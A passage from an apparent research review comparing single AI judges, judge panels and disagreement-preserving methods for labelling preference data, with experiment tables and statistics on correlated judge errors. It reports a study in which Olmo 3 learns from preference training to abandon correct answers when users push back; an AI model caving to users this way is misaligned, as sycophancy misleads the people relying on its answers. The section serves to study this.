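He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tried to measure how much each part of a preference dataset matters by changing one part at a time. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, before its preference training. For each prompt, they collected four responses from that model and four from other open models. One judge, usually Llama 3.1 70B, scored the responses from 0 to 9. Most experiments used 30,000 pairs, the same DPO settings and a fixed set of benchmarks in chat, coding, mathematics and reasoning.

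The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.3 on RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two responses, and ranked first there at the time. Llama 3.1 70B, a general model that writes its score as text, scored 84.0. Yet the model trained on Llama's labels did better than the one trained on Skywork's on every benchmark, by an average of 1.4 points. A developer who wants one good judge therefore can't just pick the top-ranked one. The result also weakens the claim that capable judges are interchangeable.

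The instructions to the judge mattered more. When Llama scored one response at a time with no guidelines, the trained model averaged 43.45, up from 34.03 before preference training. When Llama saw two responses side by side, the average was 41.47, and adding general scoring guidelines gave 41.30. The most elaborate version, with written explanations and a checklist for each task, gave 40.33. A much smaller Llama model wrote those checklists, which may partly explain why they did badly.

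He and colleagues repeated this test with Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, adding a comparison between Meta and a developer other than OpenAI, which the Tülu 3 test lacked. With the simplest instructions, Qwen's labels gave an average of 43.42, almost identical to Llama's 43.45, because differences on individual benchmarks cancelled out. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, Qwen's labels gave 37.2 and Llama's 33.8, while on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, Llama's led by 7.20 to 6.81.

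Finally, the researchers added their improvements one after another, using 14,000 pairs each time:

| Change | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the judge compares two responses | 40.37 | |
| Annotation: the judge scores each response alone | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Response pairs: better selection | 44.61 | 2.46 |
| Instructions: better selection of prompts | 45.68 | 1.07 |

They paired each response from the model in training with one from another model, and required the chosen response to score at least 8 and the rejected one to score 2 or 3 points lower. They preferred prompts on which different models' responses got similar scores, because these force the model to learn finer distinctions.

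Two-thirds of the 5.31-point gain came from prompts and response pairs, and the rest came from asking the judge a simpler question. This is the best support for putting effort into something other than a panel. These contributions aren't fully separate, though, because the judge's scores also determine which prompts and pairs pass the filters. More accurate scores might improve all three steps, and He and colleagues didn't test scores from a panel.

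### Asking one judge five times

AIR also tested whether averaging several scores makes a judge more reliable. In one version, Llama scored each response once using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. In another, it scored each response five times with some randomness, and the researchers averaged the results. The single score led to a model that scored 1.9 points higher. The researchers suggest that random sampling adds noise.

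One could read this as evidence against panels, since a panel also averages scores. But five answers from one judge have the same bias. Suppose judge $j$ gives response $y$ the score

$$s_{jt}(y) = q(y) + b_j(y) + e_{jt}(y)$$

on attempt $t$, where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is the judge's bias towards that response and $e_{jt}$ is random variation between attempts. Let the biases have a variance of 4 across responses and the random part a variance of 1. A single sampled score then has an error variance of 5. Averaging five samples from the same judge divides only the random part by five, which leaves $4 + 1/5 = 4.2$. Averaging one sample from each of five judges with unrelated biases divides both parts, which leaves $(4 + 1)/5 = 1$.

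Greedy decoding already removes most of the random part of the error, so resampling could not have helped much in AIR. Judges on a real panel share some biases, so the panel would reduce the error less than this example suggests, but how much less can't be measured by resampling one judge.

### Cost and consistency

Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or less than four cents per prompt. Five judges at the same price would cost about $50,000, which is a small sum for a large AI company but not for a university group. The added cost matters more in reinforcement learning, where every judge has to score new responses throughout training.

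Cheap labels may also be good enough. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that labels from a weaker language model can train a stronger one more effectively than human labels. This is a reason not to pay for human labels or the strongest judge, though it doesn't show that one weak judge does as well as several.

A single scoring scale also makes filters like AIR's easier to apply. With a panel, a developer would have to adjust each judge's scores first or set a separate threshold for each.

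A developer can also check one judge against itself. In a small experiment, *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) had a judge assess 382 pairs twice to check for position bias, and kept only the 307 (about 80%) on which the verdicts matched. This takes twice as many judgments as a single pass and removes pairs with inconsistent verdicts, but it doesn't remove a stable bias, such as self-preference, which would produce the same wrong answer both times.

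### What open recipes use

Developers of recent open models who describe their preference data often use one judge, and some pairs are labelled without an AI judge. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes more than 200,000 preference pairs judged by one leading language model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small model, describes using one in-house reward model to score writing examples, people to label instruction-following pairs, and a fixed rule for safety pairs that marked the model's own refusal as the preferred response. The Japanese project behind *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also used one judge, gpt-oss-120b, but to filter the examples that its models imitate before preference training. None of these reports describes a panel of judges for labelling preferences.

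*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute, gives the most detail. Its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, learned from 200,000 pairs made with the size rule and no judge. Its chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, learned from roughly equal numbers of pairs made with that rule and pairs labelled by GPT-4.1. In the later reinforcement learning stage, one judge, Qwen3 32B, scored the open-ended chat answers.

The developers had first tried to improve the older UltraFeedback method by using a newer judge and newer models to write the responses. They compared the results on nine benchmarks:

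| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer writers | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 |
| Size rule and GPT-4.1 pairs together | 60.4 |

The newer judge and writers gave no improvement. *Olmo 3* suggests that the new writers were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. Making the rejected responses worse added two points with the same judge. This fits the view that responses matter more than judges, but the developers changed the judge and the writers together, so we can't tell what the newer judge would have done alone. The advice to make the quality gap as large as possible also conflicts with AIR, where moderate gaps beat large ones by 5.42 points.

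Combining the two kinds of pairs scored 2.8 points higher than using the better kind alone, and about two-thirds of that gain came from a single reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The result doesn't isolate the effect of using several judges, because only one of the sources was a judge and the responses differed too. An advocate of diversity could still cite it, since a model seems to learn different things from the two sources of labels.

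Benchmark averages can also hide changes in behaviour that matter for alignment. Training on the size-rule pairs of Geng and colleagues gave a slightly higher average on general benchmarks than training on the full Tülu 3 preference data (63.4 against 63.0), but a lower score on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (74.7 against 79.1), which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

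Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a larger effect in Olmo 3. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model factual questions it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Training on the size-rule pairs alone raised the figure to 35%, while training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone produced less than half the increase seen with the full data. Hardly any of the pairs involved a user correcting the model, and those that did showed no sycophancy.

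The difference probably comes from the models that wrote the responses, not from the judge. Under the size rule, the large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and the small one wrote every rejected response. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the trained model seems to have learned this habit along with the better answers. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. The GPT-4.1 pairs came from a pool of 23 models, so the chosen responses didn't all share one model's habits.

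## The case for keeping disagreement in the labels

Advocates of a panel and of one good judge both want to give each pair the right label. Other researchers argue that many pairs have no single right label, because people legitimately differ over them. On such pairs, a majority vote discards the dissenting votes that a varied panel was meant to add.

Such pairs may be common. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators sorted 150 pairs from six preference datasets, and a majority judged that 106 of the prompts allowed more than one correct answer. People might still agree on which answer they like better, so 106 is an upper estimate of the number of pairs they would disagree on.

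### Three ways to record a 60/40 split

Take the harmful request discussed earlier, and suppose that 60% of people prefer the response that explains the problem (A) and 40% prefer the one-line refusal (B). A developer could record this in three ways:

| Treatment | What the dataset contains | Fitted reward gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A as the chosen response every time | No upper limit |
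| Pooled individual labels | A chosen 60% of the time, B 40% | ln 1.5, about 0.41 |
| Labels kept by source | Every label, with the person, group or judge that gave it | A separate gap for each source, positive for some and negative for others |

With majority labels, the Bradley-Terry formula fits better as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so only the limits on training stop the gap from growing. A larger panel makes this worse. If a new judge is drawn at random from this population to label each pair of this kind, A wins 60% of the pairs. With a majority vote of five such judges, A wins 68%, and with 25 judges, 85%. Using a single judge for the whole dataset is no better, since that judge may pick the same style every time.

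Pooled labels preserve the split in the reward, but not necessarily in what the trained model writes. The best fit for DPO multiplies the odds of A against B by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is a factor of about 58, so a model that was equally likely to write either response before training would write A rather than B about 98% of the time afterward.

Keeping the labels separate by source loses no information. But the developer must then either adapt the model to each user, which requires knowing something about the user, or choose a rule for combining the groups' rewards.

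### What anonymous labels can't reveal

Pooled labels might seem good enough for a developer who just wants one model that suits people on average. They aren't, because they don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose half of the raters have a reward gap of +3 in favour of A and the other half have a gap of −1. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.953 + 0.269) \approx 0.61$$

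A also wins 61% of comparisons if everyone has a gap of 0.45, so the labels look the same even though the average gap in the first population is 1. The labels can even suggest the wrong sign for the average gap. If 60% of raters have a gap of +2 and 40% have a gap of −4, A wins 54% of comparisons, although the average gap of −0.4 favours B.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. If there are at least two types of user, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from any number of anonymous comparisons. One proof starts from any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number and adds enough indifferent people to restore the original average. For example, if everyone's reward for A is 1 higher than for B, A wins 73% of comparisons. If instead 1% of people have a gap of 100 and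 the rest have no preference, the average gap is still 1, but A wins only 50.5%. With larger multipliers, the labels become indistinguishable from coin flips.

The result matters only if the average is the right target. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural one. Since labels reveal only differences in reward, adding a constant to all of one person's rewards shouldn't change the combined ranking. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement, and equal weights are the obvious choice. They add that the choice is ultimately social, and a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

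The Bradley-Terry model also measures how strongly someone prefers an answer by how consistently they pick it. Picking A 95% of the time implies a score gap of about 3, while picking it 62% of the time implies a gap of 0.5, so averaging the gaps gives decisive people more influence than hesitant ones. This weighting is questionable for people and more so for AI judges, whose consistency depends partly on how much randomness the developer allows when sampling their answers.

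The average can still be recovered in favourable cases. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) replace the usual loss with one that depends on which response people prefer, without fitting how often they prefer it. They prove that this recovers the ordering of responses by average reward under mild assumptions. Those assumptions have to exclude populations like the one above, in which the majority and the average favour different responses. In a simulation with artificial personas, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

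### What pooled training produces instead

Building on earlier work, Shirali and colleagues show that with enough data, DPO on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count rather than by average reward. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random labeller prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset.

One example has three equally common types of reader. The first strongly prefers long summaries (reward 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), the second has the opposite taste, and the third slightly prefers medium ones (1, against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, at 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But medium summaries have the highest Borda count, because two of the three types prefer them in each pairwise comparison. DPO therefore favours medium summaries, even though no type of reader strongly prefers them.

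The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then varied how often each answer option appeared as an alternative. This could change the ranking on 306 questions, and on 136 of those it changed the top option. So when people disagree, changing which models write the responses can change which response wins, even if the judges and their opinions stay the same.

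Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Panacea* that pooled training may also produce a model that suits no labeller. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices, that everyone agrees about each separate quality of a response, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and that each person's overall reward is a weighted sum of these qualities. Labellers then differ only in their weights. Pooled training optimises for the average of those weights, with each labeller counted in proportion to the number of labels they gave. If half of the labels come from people who put 90% of the weight on helpfulness and half from people who put 90% on harmlessness, the model learns to weight the two equally, which neither group does.

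The theorem is weaker than it first appears, because it states only that the model could be misaligned with every labeller. A compromise that matches nobody exactly may still be acceptable to everyone. The proof also assumes that pooling averages the labellers' rewards, since it inserts each labeller's true reward into the training objective. Shirali and colleagues show that this averaging isn't generally possible with anonymous comparisons. They treat the average as a goal that pooled training misses, while Zhong and colleagues think users should be able to avoid it.

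*Panacea* instead uses separate labels for each quality and trains one model that takes the weight of each quality as an input, so a user can set the balance. Zhong and colleagues tested it with up to ten qualities. The method doesn't need a panel of judges, since one judge can score every quality, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback.

### Using labels from known sources

Even a little information about who gave each label helps. If the data contain pairs of labels from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and use that estimate to correct DPO approximately.

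If every type of user labels every pair, their method can recover the average exactly by training only on pairs where all types agree. In the earlier example, a rater with a gap of +3 and a rater with a gap of −1 both choose A with a probability of $0.953 \times 0.269 = 25.6\%$, and both choose B with a probability of $0.047 \times 0.731 = 3.5\%$. When they agree, they therefore choose A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. This is the sum of their two gaps, so dividing it by the number of raters gives the correct average of 1.

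Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-like loss that reliably finds the best model for the average must ignore the pairs on which types disagree. This result supports consensus labels, which is unexpected because the researchers want to represent disagreement. But it relies on raters who sometimes choose against their own preference, in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. AI judges that always give the same answer don't do this, so if one picks A and another picks B, they will never agree and the method learns nothing from the pair.

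The researchers tested the method by training Llama 3 8B on a dialogue dataset, which they relabelled for three simulated types of user who liked long, short or medium-length text. Ordinary DPO on anonymous labels ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, compared with 71.7% for the consensus method. For reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. The researchers kept drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so these results don't reflect the method's main drawback, which is that it would lose many pairs in real data. As an alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data, which uses every pair but requires more training and storage.

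### Margins, preference types and three-way choices

Other methods use disagreement to adjust training without trying to recover an exact average. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar and colleagues kept the original label on each pair but asked Llama 3 70B to judge the pair ten times, with some randomness. They turned the votes into a margin:

$$m = \frac{\left|v - n/2\right|}{n/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgments and $v$ is the number that favour one of the two responses. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a 6–4 vote gives 0.2 and an even split gives 0. The training loss subtracts the margin from the reward gap, which pushes the reward model to separate the two responses further when the votes agree.

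To test the reward model, three annotators estimated how many of ten people would prefer each response in the 150 pairs. The margin raised the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers, and left it at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer. The largest improvement, from 0.47 to 0.66, was on just 25 pairs from PRISM. The correlation fell on two of the six datasets.

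The human target was a guess about other people's preferences, not a poll. Ten samples from one model also measure that model's uncertainty, which may not match how much people disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can approximate varied preferences. A panel of models could supply the votes instead, but they didn't try one.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train a separate model for each type of labeller without knowing the types in advance. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of the model and repeats two steps:

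1. For each labeller, it estimates the probability of belonging to each type, based on how well each copy predicts that labeller's choices.
2. It trains each copy with DPO on all the labels, giving more weight to labellers who probably belong to that copy's type.

If each person gives only one two-way comparison, it can be impossible to identify the different types of people. Suppose half of a population prefers long answers and half prefers short ones, and everyone assigns rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to long, medium and short answers in their own order of preference. Every pair of lengths then splits 50/50, as it would if nobody cared about length. Asking people to pick the best of three would distinguish the two populations, because the medium answer would win 12% of the time in the divided one and a third of the time in the indifferent one.

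Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such three-way choices identify the whole distribution of preferences. The result requires unlimited users, responses that vary enough, rewards that are linear in known features, and no link between a user's type and the responses shown to that user. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that best-of-three choices are both sufficient and necessary for a similar result in a different statistical model.

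In a test with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, each user made a single choice. The table gives the share of held-out choices that the models predicted correctly. For methods with several models, it gives the result of the best model for each personality.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (its opposite) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
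| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed groups and slightly hurt the third. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in each choice. Knowing the types helped far more, and this is easier with AI judges than with anonymous crowds. A developer always knows which judge gave a label, and each judge can label thousands of pairs, so the developer can learn each judge's preferences from ordinary two-way comparisons. However, those preferences may not match those of any group of people.

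### RE-PO: disagreement as unreliability

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, take the opposite approach. They cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in alignment datasets may have corrupted or inconsistent labels, and they treat this as noise to remove. Their method assumes that every pair has one true label and that annotator $k$ gives it with probability $\eta_k$, the annotator's reliability. During training, RE-PO calculates a confidence for each label:

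$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

Here $p$ is the trained model's current probability that the label is correct. The method sets each annotator's reliability to the average confidence in that annotator's labels, and the two estimates improve together. If the model is 90% sure that A is better, and an annotator with a reliability of 0.7 chose B, the confidence in that label is 21%. Training then pushes the model mostly towards A, against the recorded label.

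Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 human annotators. They scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and that of Mistral 7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. The improvement held with a different evaluator model.

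Some of the labels RE-PO discounted were clearly mistakes, such as choices of off-task answers. But in the 60/40 example, the method would also treat people who consistently prefer short refusals as unreliable. AlpacaEval 2 can't show whether RE-PO discounted preferences like these, because it scores models on one evaluator's preferences. Removing minority preferences could raise that score just as removing errors would. The gains also may not depend on estimating each annotator's reliability separately. On UltraFeedback prompts, where Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from a single annotator, RE-PO raised Mistral's length-corrected win rate by 7 points over DPO, a larger gain than on MultiPref.

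### Telling errors from differences in values

The main objection to keeping disagreement among AI judges is that much of it may be error. If one judge picks the wrong president of South Africa, preserving its vote adds a false label, not a minority view. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that disagreement may also come from an underspecified task, and therefore doesn't treat its measure of uncertainty as an estimate of labelling noise.

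Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of data could separate these causes. They prove that anonymous two-way labels reveal only the overall balance between A and B. An even split, for instance, is compatible with three very different populations:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves when asked again | People who abstain if allowed |
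|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie but has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people twice shows whether their differences last, and letting them abstain shows whether they see a tie. In the 60/40 example, two randomly chosen people with fixed preferences disagree 48% of the time, but each gives the same answer when asked again. If everyone instead chose A with a probability of 60%, two people would still disagree 48% of the time, and one person's two answers would differ just as often. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties, so training can use those answers too. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed their results only on synthetic data.

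These tests cost little to run on AI judges, but the results are harder to interpret. A judge that always gives its most likely answer will give the same verdict every time, so all its disagreements with other judges look lasting. A better test would change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the responses or the wording of the instructions, and check whether the verdict stays the same.

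Lasting disagreement may still come from bias, since a judge's preference for long answers or for its own style is as stable as any value. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all lasting disagreement reflects legitimate differences. A developer could look for such biases by checking how often the dissenting judge is wrong on questions with known answers, and whether it still dissents after another model rewrites both responses to the same length and style. Dissent that passes both checks is more likely to reflect a difference in values, but it represents people only if the share of them who would choose the same response is similar to the share of judges who did.

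## How much independent information a panel of models provides

A panel can correct one judge's mistake only if most of the other judges don't share it. Researchers can measure how often judges err together on items with known answers, then work out how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose that $k$ judges score an item, that each judge's error has a variance of $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

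$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1 + (k-1)r\big]$$

Averaging $m$ independent judges would leave a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The effective number of votes is the value of $m$ that makes the two variances equal:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r} = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)/k}$$

If the errors are unrelated, the effective number equals $k$, and if they are identical, it equals 1. In the second form, the term $(1-r)/k$ shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, so the effective number rises towards $1/r$ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.4, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, nine to 2.1, and a hundred to just under the limit of 2.5. When verdicts are either right or wrong, researchers code each mistake as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, and use the mean correlation over all pairs of judges as $r$.

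### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of the three sets in ChaosNLI and 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. In ChaosNLI, 100 people had labelled every item, and the study counted the most common human label as correct. In two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations.

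| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if the judges erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel was about as accurate as its best judge on MNLI and less accurate on the other three datasets, including the preference pairs. On MNLI, five judges provided as much information as 1.96 independent votes on average, and adding the other four raised this by only 0.22. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the majority vote slightly more accurate.

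The comparison with the best judge assumes that a developer knows which judge that is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on RewardBench and SNLI, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, less often than the panel and close to the average judge's 67.5%. A panel can therefore protect a developer from choosing a poor judge, even if it doesn't beat the best one.

### Shared mistakes or shared difficulty

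Judges could err together just because some items are hard for everyone. To separate this from shared mistakes, Kohli used human disagreement as a measure of difficulty:

1. Sort the items into three groups, according to how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
2. Within each group, shuffle each judge's record of right and wrong verdicts among the items, separately from the other judges' records. Each judge keeps its error rate on easy, medium and hard items, but any tendency to miss the same items as another judge disappears.
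3. Calculate the mean correlation again, and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.

After shuffling, the mean correlation on MNLI was 0.060, compared with 0.391 in the real data, and no shuffle came close to the real figure. Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains only about 15% of the correlation. Dividing items into three groups is a coarse measure, however, and some items may be hard for language models without dividing people. The judges would still share that weakness, so a vote wouldn't correct it.

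All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of them, the judges labeled the item a contradiction and most people did not. Some of the 51 may not be mistakes, since on average 35% of people gave the same answer as the panel.

### Better ways to combine votes

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, regardless of what is known about each one. The standard alternative, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, alternates between two estimates, much like RE-PO. It estimates each judge's typical errors from the currently most likely answers, then updates those answers by giving more weight to judges that seem reliable. The method assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. If several judges share a mistake, their agreement makes them all look reliable.

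In Kohli's tests, this method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI, lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI, and barely changed it on the other two sets. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy added at most 0.2 points. A third method gave more weight to judges whose errors were less correlated with the others'. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, still below the best judge, and lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

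Kohli concludes that no weighting can make up for the shortage of independent votes. This is too general, because the limit of $1/r$ applies to an equally weighted average. Suppose one judge's score is $q + b$, where $q$ is quality and $b$ is a bonus for length, and another judge's is $q + 2b$. Their errors are perfectly correlated, yet doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives exactly $q$. This works only if the judges' biases differ in size and the developer can estimate those sizes.

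In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to do this without human labels. Their method looks for a few hidden factors that explain why the judges' scores rise and fall together. It treats the strongest factor as quality and the rest as shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. They tested two versions with 11 to 20 small judges, each with at most 14 billion parameters. The table shows agreement with human labels on five preference tasks.

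| Method | Chatbot Arena | PKU (better) | PKU (safer) | SHP | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Average score | 55.1% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 63.4% | 68.3% |
| Dawid-Skene | 54.6% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor, the version designed for either-or judgments, beat the majority vote on all five tasks, by 3 to 21 points. Modelling shared bias can therefore help a panel of weak judges a lot. But the main comparison leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show that the panel was better than that judge alone. The method would also fail if length influenced the judges' shared preferences more than quality did, because it would then treat length as quality. To catch this, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against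 a small set of human ratings.

### A panel that beat its best member

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) report a similar correlation but a better result for the panel. At Amazon, they had judges check product data, such as whether a description supports, contradicts or doesn't settle the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Seven models from different developers each judged 12,726 products with three different prompts, for 21 judge configurations in total. The mean correlation of their errors was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote was still right on 95.2% of items, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

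| Panel | Judgments per item | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

With three judgments per item, using three models was 1.9 points better than using three prompts. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between prompts given to the same model and 0.34 between different models. Scarinci and colleagues describe this as a benefit of combining model families, but they tested only one model from each family. The result therefore supports adding different models over rewording the prompt, but it doesn't show whether a second model from the same developer would help less than one from another.

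Part of the panel's lead comes from how the researchers made the reference labels. The process that generated the data gave each item a provisional label. The researchers accepted this label without review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened on 88.9% of items, and an expert decided the rest. On the accepted items, the panel's majority is right by definition, and any judge that disagreed with it counts as wrong.

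In an audit of 400 accepted items, the expert overturned 12, which implies that the panel was wrongly counted as right on about 2.1% of all items. Correcting for this lowers its accuracy to about 93.1%. If the best configuration made the same mistakes, its accuracy would fall by the same amount and the panel would still lead by three points. If it was right on all of those items, its accuracy would rise to 94.2% and it would overtake the panel. The true result is probably between these two cases, so the panel may well be better, but by less than three points.

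The tasks also differ. A product description usually determines the right answer, so many errors may be slips that other judges don't repeat, while the judges in Kohli's test shared a tendency to see contradictions. This can't be the whole explanation, since RewardBench also has fixed answers and the best judge won there by 2.8 points.

### Why the same correlation can give different results

The effective number of votes also doesn't determine how often a majority is right, or even whether it is right more often than a single judge. For example, two panels of three judges could both be worth 1.7 votes, with every judge right 80% of the time and an error correlation of 0.375 between every pair. In the first panel, all three judges are wrong together on 10% of items, and each is wrong alone on a different 10%. The majority is then right 90% of the time. In the second, each pair is wrong together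 on a different 10% of items, and the judges make no other errors. The majority is then wrong on 30% of items and right on 70%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between three or more models don't determine how often all of them fail together. That rate limits how accurate any vote can be, because a vote can't select a correct answer that no model gave. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.1% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations.

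In a smaller pool of 15 models, the mean correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one, which corresponds to 2.0 and 2.4 effective votes. On the harder benchmark, the best model answered 85% of questions correctly, while at least one of the 15 was right on 97%. Choosing a correct model whenever there was one would therefore have raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. But on the easier mixture, none of the four methods Chen tried reliably identified which model to trust based on the question. These models were answering questions rather than judging responses, so the exact figures may not apply to preference labels.

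### Do stronger models err more alike?

Early evidence suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

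They then estimated what makes two models more likely to agree on wrong answers. On Helm, having the same developer raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points. Raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation (a typical difference between models) raised agreement by about 5.5 points, and by more if the other model was also accurate. On Hugging Face, having the same developer had the larger effect, at 6.6 points compared with about 1.4 for accuracy.

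*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models. Similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. The similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa and corrects for the agreement expected from models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors, so two models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. It also uses the probabilities each model gives to the answer options, not only its top choice. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

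Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the shared errors, because strong models that agree on the right answer would all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. Only 5.5% of the answers in the key looked faulty, and removing them hardly changed the models' shared errors.

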